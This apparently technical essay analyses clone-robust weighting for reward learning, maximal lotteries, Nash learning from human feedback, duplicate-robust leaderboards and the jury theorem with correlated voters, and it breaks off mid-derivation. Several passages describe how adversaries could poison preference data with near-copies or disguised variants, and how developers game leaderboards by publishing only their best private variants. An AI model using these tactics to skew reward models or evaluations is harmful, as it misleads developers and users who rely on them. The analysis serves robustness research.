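A developer can easily handle exact copies by splitting one response's weight among them instead of pooling their comparisons. In the three-group example, where a copy of c put b ahead of a, responses a and b each get a weight of 1/3 as opponents, and c and its copy each get 1/6. Response a then has an average win rate of 1/3 × 0.50 + 1/3 × 0.64 + 2 × 1/6 × 0.45, or 53%, the same as before the copying, and the order is still a, b, c.

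Merging near-copies works less well, because the rewards jump when the similarity between two texts crosses the threshold, wherever the threshold is set. If it is a cosine of 0.95, changing a comma in a second version of c could lower its cosine with the first from 0.951 to 0.949 and so put b ahead of a.

Another problem is that a long chain of small edits can turn an answer into its opposite, with each version similar enough to the one before it to pass the threshold. Merging the whole chain puts opposite answers in one group, and any place to cut it is arbitrary. The underlying difficulty, described in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026), is that similarity fades gradually with distance, but sharing a weight is straightforward only if two items either are duplicates or aren't. A clone-robust weight avoids the threshold by letting options share more influence the closer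 they are.

### Weighting responses by territory

Hydrologists have long faced a similar problem when estimating a region's average rainfall from rain gauges. They can weight each gauge by the area nearer to it than to any other gauge, so that five gauges in one town don't count five times. The map of these areas is called a Voronoi diagram.

Procaccia and colleagues weight responses in the same way. They start with a space 𝒮 of possible responses, each represented by its embedding, and a set M of responses that raters have compared. The weight of a response y in M is

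$$w(y) = \frac{\text{volume of the part of } \mathcal{S} \text{ that is nearer to } y \text{ than to any other response in } M}{\text{volume of } \mathcal{S}}$$

If several responses are equally near to a point, they share it equally, so the weights always add up to 1. The weights then enter the loss that determines the rewards:

$$L_w(r) = -\sum_{x \neq y} w(x)\,w(y)\,p(x \succ y)\,\log \sigma\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w(x)\,r(x)^2$$

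A comparison between two crowded responses therefore counts for much less than one between two isolated responses. If all the weights are equal, the method gives the same rewards as standard reward learning.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Three options sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The option at (1, 0) is nearest to one quarter of the square, and the other two divide the rest equally. Then someone adds a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1):

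| Option | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

Most of the near-copy's weight comes from the option it resembles. Together the two have a weight of 0.420, compared with 0.375 for that option alone before the near-copy was added. With equal weights, the share would have risen from a third to a half.

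### Why the rewards barely move

The weighted loss has the same link to win rates as the standard one, except that each opponent now counts in proportion to its weight. At the minimum, every response x satisfies

$$\sum_{y} w(y)\,p(x \succ y) = \sum_{y} w(y)\,\sigma\bigl(r(x)-r(y)\bigr) + \lambda\, r(x)$$

The left-hand side is the weighted average win rate, and responses have the same order by reward as by this rate.

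Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones by moving from the old data to the new in three steps. They first keep the old responses but use the new weights, giving x the combined weight of x and its near-copy x′. If x′ is very close to x, these are almost the old weights. They then split x into two responses with identical win rates, which changes no rewards because only the pair's total weight matters. Finally, they replace the win rates copied from x with the true ones for x′, which are nearly the same under the assumption that each rater values similar texts similarly. Halpern and colleagues state the result under a weaker assumption, that the population's win rates change gradually with the text.

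It remains to check that small changes in the weights and win rates can't have a large effect on the rewards. Take the response whose reward rises most, say by D. No other response has gained on it, so for given weights its predicted average win rate can't have fallen, while the penalty term has grown by λD. The equation can balance only if λD is no larger than the disturbance from the new weights and win rates. The same reasoning limits the largest fall. (It also gets round a slip in the published proof, which at the last step uses the smallest weight in the original set instead of the smallest in the enlarged set. The latter can shrink to zero as the copy approaches.)

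The guarantee doesn't specify how close a copy has to be in practice. To get an idea, we can put responses a, b and c from the three-group example at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), and add a version of c with the same win rates somewhere along the top edge:

| Distance of the new version from c | Weighted win rate of a | Weighted win rate of b |
|---|---|---|
| No new version | 0.516 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.516 | 0.501 |
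| 0.1 | 0.513 | 0.511 |
| 0.2 | 0.510 | 0.520 |

At a distance of 0.01 the new version has almost no effect. At 0.1 it nearly closes the gap, and at 0.2 it puts b ahead. With equal weights, b would lead by 0.535 to 0.510 at every distance. The weights therefore help a great deal against close copies but much less against loose paraphrases.

### Similar responses with very different weights

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that these weights can treat nearly identical items very differently. In the unit square, for example, the two similar options have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, a ratio of about 1 to 16, because the added option lies between the original and almost everything else.

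The imbalance gets worse as the copy moves closer to the original. At a distance of 0.01, the original has a weight of 0.0025 and the copy has 0.377. If the two coincide, they tie for every point and each has a weight of 0.1875. The individual weights therefore jump when the options become identical, although their sum changes smoothly.

This does no harm in the proof above, because only the sum matters when both responses have nearly the same win rates. Real data are noisier. The original might have been compared with each rival 1,000 times, and the near-copy only ten. The loss uses the proportion of wins and ignores the number of comparisons, so nearly all of the pair's influence would depend on those ten. An adversary could exploit this by adding a near-copy on the inner side of a well-tested response to take over its weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer mention this danger in connection with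 data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a dataset.

### Three requirements that conflict

Berriaud and Wattenhofer mainly want to weight the tasks in a benchmark, but their framework applies to any finite set of items with distances between them. They propose several requirements:

- Positivity: every item has some weight.
- Symmetry: items that the distances can't tell apart have equal weight. If three items are equally far from one another, each has a third.
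- Clone fairness: items that are very close together have nearly equal weights, whatever else is in the set.
- Continuity: moving the items slightly, without adding or removing any, changes each weight only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near-copy barely affects items beyond a certain distance from the original.

The obvious next requirement is exact sharing, or class continuity. If we replace each item with a tight cluster of near-copies, each cluster's total weight should be close to the weight of the item it replaced. This requirement seems to follow from ordinary intuitions about duplicates, and the proof for the weighted likelihood relies on it.

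However, exact sharing and symmetry together rule out clone fairness. Suppose one item sits at the origin of a three-dimensional space and three others lie close together at a distance of about 1. The cluster effectively counts as one item, so symmetry and exact sharing give it a total weight of 1/2, but they conflict with clone fairness over how to divide that weight among the three items.

If the three items form a small equilateral triangle facing the origin, each has a weight of 1/6 by symmetry. If two of them are instead very close together, even compared with the size of the cluster, exact sharing treats this pair as one item, which is symmetric with the third. The third item then has a weight of 1/4, and the two in the pair have 1/8 each.

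These limits stay the same however small we make the whole cluster. The three items can therefore be almost identical while one has twice the weight of each of the others, which violates clone fairness. That item's weight also depends on the exact arrangement of the cluster, and is close to 1/6 in one arrangement and 1/4 in the other.

Exact sharing applies at every scale, so it divides a cluster's weight first among the smaller clusters within it, then among their members. Under fairness, nothing below a certain scale affects the weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep fairness and give up exact sharing. Their choice may be better for benchmark tasks, but it causes problems for reward learning.

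### Local voting

Their own weights use a radius r instead of a reference space. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Draw a ball of radius r around every item.
2. Treat every point inside at least one ball as a voter.
3. Let each voter divide one vote equally among the items within distance r.
4. Divide each item's votes by the total number of votes, which is the volume that the balls cover together.

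For a set of items S, the weight of x is

$$g_r(x) = \frac{1}{\text{vol}(B_r(S))}\int_{B_r(x)} \frac{dz}{\text{number of items within } r \text{ of } z}$$

where B_r(x) is the ball around x and B_r(S) is the region covered by all the balls.

On a line, a ball is an interval. Suppose the items are at 0, 0.2 and 3, and r is 1. The first two intervals run from −1 to 1 and from −0.8 to 1.2, so they overlap over a length of 1.8. Each of these two items gets the length of 0.2 that only its interval covers, plus half of the overlap, for a total of 1.1. The item at 3 gets the full length of its interval, 2, because no other interval overlaps it. The intervals cover 4.2 in all, so the weights are about 0.262, 0.262 and 0.476. Without the item at 0.2, the other two would each have a weight of 0.5.

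Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that these weights satisfy positivity, symmetry, clone fairness and continuity, as well as locality for items at least 2r from the copied one. Clone fairness holds because most voters treat two nearby items identically. If x and y are a small distance δ apart, every voter within r − δ of x is also within r of y and gives both the same share. Only voters in a thin shell near the edge of the balls can give them different shares, so in n dimensions the two weights differ by at most 4nδ/r for small δ. Every weight is at least 1 divided by the square of the number of items, whereas a Voronoi weight can be arbitrarily small.

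An item within 2r of the copied one has less protection. Suppose there are only two items, at 0 and 1, and r is again 1. Each has a weight of 0.5. If someone adds an exact copy of the item at 0, three items instead of two share the overlap, and the weight of the item at 1 falls to 0.444. As more copies are added, it falls towards 1/3, the weight from the part of its interval that the copies don't cover.

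As a result, putting these weights into the weighted likelihood doesn't guarantee stable rewards. Suppose a, b and c lie on a line, with b and c a distance r apart and a far away. In the three-group population, a has a weighted win rate 0.041 higher than b's. One copy of c, even an exact one, reduces the lead to 0.030, and unlimited copies reduce it to 0.008. Although a stays ahead, the robustness that Procaccia and colleagues define requires the change to vanish as the copy approaches the original. For learning rewards from plentiful comparisons, stable totals matter more than an equal split within each pair, so Voronoi weights seem the better choice in theory. Local voting is better if comparisons are scarce or the items' individual weights matter in themselves.

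### Calculating the weights

Overlapping balls can divide a space into as many as 2^m regions for m items, so exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. Berriaud and Wattenhofer estimate the weights by sampling. For each item, they draw random points from its ball, count the items within distance r of each point, and average the reciprocals of these counts. They then divide each item's average by the sum of all the averages.

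The number of points needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the dimension of the space. With 100 items, the paper's formula requires about 415 million points per item to guarantee with 95% confidence that every weight is within 0.01 of its true value, and 0.01 is as large as the average weight. That is a worst-case figure. 10,000 points per item would usually be enough, since each average would then have a standard error of at most 0.005. The paper also describes a method for computing a single weight, with a running time that grows only in proportion to the number of items.

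High dimension also reduces the overlap between nearby balls. On a line, two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share 95% of their length. In 1,500 dimensions, roughly the size of the embeddings in the Paris experiment, they share only about 5% of their volume. For two texts to share half of their votes, the radius would have to be about 29 times the distance between them. If a developer set the radius to the distance at which texts start to look like duplicates, all the weights would be almost equal and the method would have almost no effect. The fairness guarantee also becomes very weak, because it ensures that two weights differ by at most 0.01 only when the texts are closer than about 1/600,000 of the radius.

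The proof of symmetry works only for Euclidean (straight-line) distance. With city-block distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical differences, balls become diamonds. Two items can then be equally far from a third while their diamonds overlap with its diamond by different amounts, depending on direction, so they get different weights even though their distances are the same. Embeddings scaled to length 1 avoid this problem because cosine and straight-line distance rank all pairs in the same order. A measure such as the number of edits needed to turn one text into another may still have it.

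*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* proposes a construction that works for any distance measure. It links each pair of items within r of each other and treats two items as equivalent if they have the same neighbours, counting each item as its own neighbour. This equivalence is transitive, unlike the links, so it avoids the problem with chains. One rule gives each group of equivalent items the same total weight and divides it equally within the group.

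In the example with items at 0, 0.2 and 3, the first two are equivalent when r is between 0.2 and 2.8, and each has a weight of 1/4. For other values of r, each of the three items has a weight of 1/3. Averaging over r from 0 to 3 gives weights of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48, almost the same as local voting with a radius of 1. A near-copy and its original have the same neighbours for most values of r, so a small change in the distance between them changes the average only a little.

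### Who chooses the distance, the radius and the space?

All these methods require a choice of distance, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the user. This choice can affect the weights more than the formula does. If an embedding mainly reflects style, ten different facts written in the same tone will share the weight of one option, and a single fact written in ten tones will get the weight of ten. If the embedding places a medical answer close to its negation, the two will also share one weight, even though following one of them could kill the patient.

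The radius also matters. Here are the local-voting weights for the items at 0, 0.2 and 3 with different radii:

| Radius | Item at 0 | Item at 0.2 | Item at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.476 |
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.312 | 0.372 |

With a very small radius, all items count as different, and with a very large one, they all count as nearly the same. The weights are equal or close to equal either way, so equal weighting is an assumption about how similar the items are. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that a developer can average the weights over many radii and keep the same guarantees. This makes the result less dependent on any single radius, but the developer still has to decide how much each radius counts.

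Voronoi weights require a reference space instead of a single radius, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer consider the choice of space more subjective. If the space runs from −1 to 4, items at 0, 0.2 and 3 have weights of 0.22, 0.30 and 0.48. If it runs from 0 to 3, the same items have weights of 0.03, 0.50 and 0.47, so the first loses most of its weight.

Nobody knows the boundaries of the space of possible text responses. In the Paris experiment, Procaccia and colleagues used a cube with sides of length 1 in the embedding space and estimated the weights from 100,000 random points, an average of 50 for each of the about 2,000 descriptions. In 1,500 dimensions, a random point in such a cube is typically more than 10 units from every text, although no two texts can be more than 2 units apart. The weights therefore depend almost entirely on regions that contain no text.

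Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that many points in the cube may not correspond to reasonable answers. They also tried a space in which each coordinate had to be within a factor of two of the corresponding coordinate of some observed text. The rewards remained stable in both spaces when clones were added, but this doesn't show that the original weights were right.

### Why should equal volume mean equal importance?

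Procaccia and colleagues interpret the weighted loss as an estimate of the loss a developer would get from a dataset containing every possible response, with each missing response replaced by its nearest observed neighbour. The rain-gauge method estimates average rainfall over a region in the same way. A water company wants that average because every square kilometre collects rain, but it is much less clear why anyone would want an average over the volume of an embedding space.

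Volume also depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose three answers differ only in length, at 10, 100 and 1,000 words, and possible answers have between 1 and 1,000 words. If we measure length in words, the Voronoi weight of the shortest answer is about 0.05. The logarithm of the number of words is just as reasonable a scale, because the difference between 10 and 20 words matters more than that between 910 and 920, and on that scale the weight is 0.5. Philosophers have long raised the same objection to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them.

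An adversary can exploit empty regions of the space. In the unit square, an option added at the unoccupied corner (0, 1) gets a quarter of the total weight, whether or not it makes sense as an answer. In the three-group example, submitting exact copies of c no longer makes b win, but submitting disguised copies might. One version could include a paragraph about the weather and another a joke. If the embedding places these versions far apart, each has its own territory. Local voting has the same weakness, since ten versions at least 2r from one another and from everything else together have ten times the weight of one. Clone-robust weights make manipulation harder, because varied texts take more work than copies, but a language model can produce the variations easily.

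### Responses that are common for a reason

Some options are common because people need them. Procaccia and colleagues point out that an option in reward learning can be a question together with its answer. If 900 of the 1,000 questions a company's customers ask are about resetting passwords and the other 100 are all different, weighting by distinctness would give the 900 together a small share of the total weight. A reward model that can't fit every comparison will then make more of its errors on the question customers ask most.

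The repetition of password questions is a reason to give the subject more weight, because each question comes from a customer with a stake in the answer. These questions are more like the ten friends who all want curry than the two floors of the Chinese restaurant. Repeated answers to a single question can also deserve more weight. If most drafts advise a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, the reward model needs to be especially accurate about that kind of answer, because the chatbot will give it often.

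A developer who knows how people use the chatbot can weight the data by use instead. Berriaud and Wattenhofer describe the standard method, which weights each example by its probability in use divided by its probability in the training data. If password questions make up 90% of the training data but 60% of real use, each has a weight of 2/3, and each of the other questions has a weight of 4. This method needs no reference space, and adding copies to the training data reduces the weight of each copy. But the developer needs reliable usage figures and still has to decide which questions count as password questions.

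Weighting by distinctness makes more sense when the copies come from a quirk of the program that wrote the responses, or from someone trying to influence the result, than when they reflect real demand. Embeddings can't distinguish these cases, because a cluster of similar texts looks the same whatever produced it.

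## Rankings by equilibrium, and leaderboards with duplicated models or tests

Clone-robust weights depend on a measure of how similar two responses are. Another approach, which uses only the win rates, treats the choice between responses as a game and looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

### A game between responses

Suppose two players each pick a response in secret, and a randomly chosen rater compares the two. The winner gains a point and the loser loses one. A player's expected payoff is then the majority margin:

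$$M(x,y) = p(x \succ y) - p(y \succ x)$$

In the three-group population, a beats b by 0.279, b beats c by the same margin, and c beats a by 0.099. A player who always picks a loses to one who always picks c, so the best way to play is to choose at random with the right probabilities. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p that doesn't lose on average to any response y:

$$\sum_x p(x)\,M(x,y) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y$$

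Game theorists call this an optimal mixed strategy. In a three-way cycle, the lottery must tie with each response. Tying with b requires p(a) = p(c), and tying with a requires 0.279 p(b) = 0.099 p(c). The solution is about 42% for a, 15% for b and 42% for c.

An exact copy of c has the same margins as c against a and b, and it ties with c. After the copy is added, a player can split c's 42% between the two versions in any proportion and do exactly as well as before, and the probabilities of a and b stay the same. Under standard reward learning, adding the same copy moved b ahead of a.

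Brandl, Brandt and Seedig prove in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that, under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both composition consistency and population consistency. Population consistency requires that if two separate electorates arrive at the same lottery, the combined electorate does too. Rules that don't randomise can't satisfy both properties.

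Near-copies can do more harm than exact copies. Halpern and colleagues point out that an approximate clone can change the lottery however close it is to the original. Suppose a new version of c ties with c but wins 0.1 percentage points more often against both a and b. There is then no reason to pick the old version, so its probability falls from 42% to zero and the new version replaces it. The probabilities of a and b change by only about 0.3 points, so the switch matters little if the two versions have the same content. When a contest is tied, however, a near-copy can take probability from other options. If x and y tie exactly, every mixture of them is a maximal lottery, but a near-copy of x that beats y 50.1% of the time takes all the probability.

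### What the lottery gives up

In the example, c is almost three times as likely to be drawn as b, although c has the lowest average win rate and the lowest average value to the raters. This happens because c beats a, and the margins don't measure how strongly raters prefer one response to another. The average value of a response drawn from the lottery is 2.30, compared with 2.53 for a.

Halpern and colleagues report a guarantee that makes such losses easier to accept. Suppose raters' values lie between 0 and 1 and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how sharply choices depend on differences in value. When η is large, the best response is worth at most about η/2 times as much as the lottery, on average. No rule that uses only one anonymous comparison per rater can guarantee a better ratio. With standard reward learning without a penalty, the ratio can be about twice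 as large.

Randomisation is a separate drawback, because two people who ask the same question may get different answers. That is fine for a poem but hard to defend for a dose of medicine. When there is a Condorcet winner, though, the lottery gives it all the probability even if it wins every contest narrowly, so probability isn't shared in proportion to support.

### Training a model towards the equilibrium

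Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies the same idea to a language model. It skips the reward model and trains the language model to produce answers that raters prefer to any rival model's. For one prompt with a finite list of responses and no penalty for departing from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery. In practice there are far too many possible responses to compute the solution exactly, so developers approximate it by self-play, in which the model competes against its own answers.

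*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* tested a self-play method on a small Gemma model with 2,048 simulated comparisons of three colours. When majority preferences formed a symmetrical cycle, the trained model output each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF converged on an arbitrary one. Because the options were three distinct colour words, the experiment provides little evidence about paraphrases.

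The penalty weakens the protection against copies. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, the trained model writes response y with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats an answer from the trained model, and τ is the strength of the penalty. As in RLHF, a new wording that raters value equally helps an answer only if it adds to the answer's total starting probability.

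For example, when τ = 0.1 and the starting model writes a, b and c equally often, the trained model writes a 44% of the time and c 29%. If a copy of c is added and the starting model writes all four texts equally often, the combined share of the two versions of c rises to 40% and a's share falls to 31%.

### Models as candidates, questions as voters

Leaderboards rank AI models by their results on tests or by people's votes. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the models as candidates and the tests as voters. Near-identical versions of a model are then duplicate candidates, and repeated questions are duplicate voters.

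If a leaderboard ranks models by average accuracy, adding models doesn't change the existing scores, because each score depends only on that model's own answers, but a question that appears twice counts twice. When rankings depend on opponents, duplicated models and duplicated questions can both distort them. For example, Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, asks visitors to compare answers from two models. It has used Elo scores, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. These are essentially Bradley–Terry scores on another scale, so adding many similar models can reorder the others, just as copied responses can.

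Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks:

| Tasks | Ranking of the models |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 |

Models 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons and model 3 wins seven. Then someone adds a fourth model that comes immediately behind model 2 on every task, as a slightly weaker version of it might. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16, so the tie is gone. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, but its rankings give 16.)

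The effect also occurs in real benchmarks. HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford University, has ranked models by average win rate. Zhang and Hardt showed that adding models from the bottom four fifths of its ranking could reorder the top fifth. Across 18 benchmarks, they found that the more the model rankings differed from task to task, the more an irrelevant change could move the overall ranking. This fits the result for reward learning, where copies did no harm if all raters shared one reward function.

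### Repeated prompts can move an equilibrium

A maximal lottery over models is robust to duplicated models but not to duplicated prompts, because extra prompts act as extra ballots and change the margins.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two groups of users. In both groups, model 1 beats model 2 and model 2 beats model 3. Model 1 also beats model 3 among English speakers, but loses to it among Spanish speakers. Every margin is 0.6. If 51% of the votes are English, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability. If 49% are English, model 3 narrowly beats model 1 overall, and the lottery gives models 1 and 3 49.5% each and model 2 1%. A small batch of repeated English prompts could therefore remove model 3 from the lottery.

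Their solution is a robust lottery, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible group sizes. If the range includes every possible mix of groups, repeating all of one group's prompts has no effect. Repeating only some of them still affects the lottery, because it changes the margins within the group. The method also ignores an added version of a model if it does no better than the original against any opponent.

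On LMArena votes divided by language, the ordinary lottery gave all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the fully robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes held out of the calculation, robust lotteries did better in the worst-served groups and slightly worse in the best-served ones. But someone has to choose the groups, and language was the only characteristic available in those data.

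### Testing many versions and publishing one

Developers can also exploit a leaderboard by testing versions of a model that never appear on it. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could test private variants on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested leading up to the release of Llama 4.

This is selective submission, which works through luck as well as real differences between the variants. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Cloning in Tideman's sense requires the copies to stay on the list, where they change how the rule treats the other candidates. Here only one version is on the list, so a clone-proof rule doesn't help. The organisers could require developers to publish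 every result, or retest the chosen version with new votes.

### Ratings that ignore copies

In 2018, David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, which rates models by their expected payoff against an equilibrium strategy. If several equilibria exist, it uses the one that spreads probability most evenly. Unlike the maximal lottery, Nash averaging gives every option a score. For a, b and c, the equilibrium strategy is the maximal lottery and each response scores zero, with or without a copy of c.

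Nash averaging can also use a game in which one player picks a model and the other picks a test on which that model will do badly. Copying a model or test doesn't affect the result, but the hardest tests dominate it. If a faulty answer key makes every model score zero on a test, the second player always picks that test and all the models tie.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a third player. Two players each pick a model and try to outscore the other on a task that the third player picks. The third player's payoff is the size of the gap between the two scores, so it gains nothing by picking a task that every model fails.

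Games with three players can have many equilibria, and an arbitrary choice among them could make the ratings depend on copies. The method uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random draw assigns everyone's choices and nobody would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed choice. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who ignored the draw and always picked that model, so it is never above zero. The algorithm makes the highest of these ratings as low as possible, fixes it, and then does the same for the rest. Adding an exact copy only repeats a condition the equilibrium already has to meet, so the ratings stay the same.

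On August 2024 data from LiveBench, a collection of 18 tasks, one model each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI tied for first place. Each had a different strength; Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood out at generating code, for instance, and OpenAI's GPT-4o at a word puzzle. Marris and colleagues consider the tie appropriate, because ranking models with different strengths requires judging which strength matters more.

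That is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know which models are worth keeping, but less so for a customer who needs code and doesn't care about puzzles. Ignoring repetition also means that one obscure test can have as much influence as a thousand copies of it, so a developer might reach the top group by adding a single test that only its own model passes.

### Weighting questions by leverage

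These game-based ratings compare results and ignore the text of the questions. Two near-identical questions on which models happen to score differently can therefore look like two separate tests. Kaisers, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Ratings*, use the text instead. The weight of question i is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{d}\; v_i^{\top}\Bigl(\sum_j v_j v_j^{\top} + \gamma I\Bigr)^{-1} v_i$$

where v_i is the question's embedding scaled to length 1, d is the number of coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and γ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The part after 1/d is what statisticians call leverage, and it is high when few other questions point in the same direction. A model's main rating, the spectral average, is the weighted sum of its scores. The weights depend only on the questions, so adding a model never changes the other models' ratings.

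In the paper's simplest example, three questions point in unrelated directions. A generalist scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 on them, and an expert scores 0, 0 and 1. The table shows what happens as the third question is repeated, with γ set to zero:

| Times the third question appears | Plain average: generalist | Plain average: expert | Spectral average: generalist | Spectral average: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
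| 1 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

When γ is above zero, exact copies have some effect, but their combined weight stays below 1/d however many there are. For embeddings with 768 coordinates, 1/d is 0.13%. The copies can change a rating by at most 1/d times the gap between the model's score on the copied question and the score that related questions would predict. With a plain average, enough copies would determine almost the whole score.

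The guarantee is weaker for near-copies, because small differences in wording add up until a cluster of them seems to cover many directions. In a simulation with 100 ordinary questions, a specialist overtook a generalist on the plain average after about 100 near-copies of its best question were added. On the spectral average, it took about 10,000 near-copies.

Kaisers and colleagues also looked for duplicates in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using HELM's results for 76 models on 14,042 questions. They found 106 questions that appear twice, 78 of them in both the clinical knowledge and college medicine sections. Counting looser matches, they found 740 questions that were unusually close to another one. Some differed only in typography, while others were broader rephrasings of related ideas.

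The spectral average reversed the order of 21 of the 2,850 pairs of models and left the top ten unchanged. Giving each of the 57 subjects equal weight, a common alternative, reversed 55 pairs. Duplicates therefore seem to have had little effect on this leaderboard, especially since the spectral weights also adjust for uneven coverage unrelated to copies. The method may be most useful for collections that nobody has curated or that interested parties can add to.

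### Tests that measure the same ability

Two tests can share no questions and still rank models in almost the same way. In *A Statistical Audit of Physical-AI Benchmark Redundancy*, Navasardyan and Davtyan (2026) looked for this kind of redundancy among 12 tests of the spatial and practical reasoning that robots need. They collected results for 51 models from published reports and ran 159 of the missing evaluations themselves.

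The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.49, where 1 means identical rankings. Two pairs were much higher. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which both ask about positions in images, had a correlation of 0.88. RefSpatial-Bench and Where2Place, which both ask a model to point to a location, had a correlation of 0.86.

The researchers then replaced each of the two pairs with its average and reranked the models by mean score. Of the 51 models, 22 moved by three or more places. MiMo-Embodied-7B fell nine places and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 fell eight, while GPT-4o rose nine. Scores on the two pointing tests also varied more between models than scores on any other test, so pointing would influence an average of raw scores even more than its two places out of 12 suggest.

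Tests can correlate highly just because some models are better at everything. To check this, Navasardyan and Davtyan used nine general tests to estimate each model's overall ability and removed its effect. The pointing tests still had a correlation of 0.80 and the two image tests 0.78, but the correlation between EmbSpatial and ERQA, a test of planning and reasoning for robots, fell from 0.73 to 0.20. So the pointing tests seem to measure the same specific abilities as each other, as do the two image tests, although 51 models are a small sample and the study didn't verify the published scores.

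Navasardyan and Davtyan don't claim that the merged ranking is correct. A test has no stake in the result, so merging two tests isn't unfair to them in the way that merging two voters might be. But a company whose robots spend most of their time picking things up may still want pointing to count double.

The same choice arises when developers shorten a set of tests to save money. Navasardyan and Davtyan pick tests one at a time, favouring those that separate the models widely and whose results can't be predicted from the tests already chosen. Their procedure skips Where2Place three times because RefSpatial-Bench is already in the set. In *Metritocracy*, Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues aim for a short set that represents the full one, so that if 20% of all the tests rank a model first, roughly 20% of the selected tests do too. A short set chosen this way will also reproduce any double counting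 in the full one.

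## Majority voting when voters' errors are correlated

To measure how much evidence a group loses when its members rely on the same source, such as the faulty web page about a medicine's dose, we need to know what independent voters would achieve. Condorcet's jury theorem, which dates from 1785, gives the answer under three premises:

- One of two answers is objectively correct.
- Every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and p is above one half.
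- Errors are independent. Once we know the correct answer, learning that one voter got it wrong tells us nothing about the others.

The probability that the majority of an odd number n of voters is right is then

$$M_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five voters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right much more often than any single voter.

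Adding two voters to the five shows why size helps. The new voters can change the result only if the first five split 3–2 and both new voters side with the minority. They correct a wrong majority in 6.5% of all cases and overturn a right one in 2.8%, so accuracy rises to 0.874.

If voters' errors are independent, the majority in a very large group is almost always right, even if each voter is barely better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that 100,000 voters who are each right 51% of the time would choose correctly with a probability of about 0.99999999987. No real electorate is that reliable, and Dietrich and Spiekermann blame the independence premise.

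### Five votes with one opinion

Suppose nine voters are each right 70% of the time, but five of them always vote alike, perhaps because they read the same newspaper. The five are a majority on their own, so the other four never affect the result.

| Nine voters, each right 70% of the time | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All nine independent | 0.901 |
| Five always vote alike, every vote counts | 0.700 |
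| Five always vote alike and count as one | 0.837 |

Counting the five voters as one leaves five independent votes, so the group is as accurate as five independent voters. The correction can't restore the 0.901 accuracy of nine independent voters, because four of the nine votes are duplicates.

A bloc can make the result less reliable even if it isn't a majority. If three of seven voters always vote alike, the majority is right with probability 0.766, compared with 0.837 if the three share a single vote. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, credits Owen's 1986 work with a more general version of this remedy. If voters are correlated within subgroups, an indirect vote, like that of an electoral college, can be more reliable than a direct one.

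### The effective number of voters

Most correlations are weaker than this. To measure their cost, let Xᵢ be 1 if voter i is right and 0 otherwise, so that the average of the Xᵢ is the share of correct votes. As Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, write it, the variance of this share has one part from individual voters and another from pairs:

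$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(X_i) + \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j)\Bigr)$$

If every voter is right with probability p, each individual variance is p(1 − p). There are n(n − 1) covariances, since the sum counts each pair in both orders, and they average ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. Therefore

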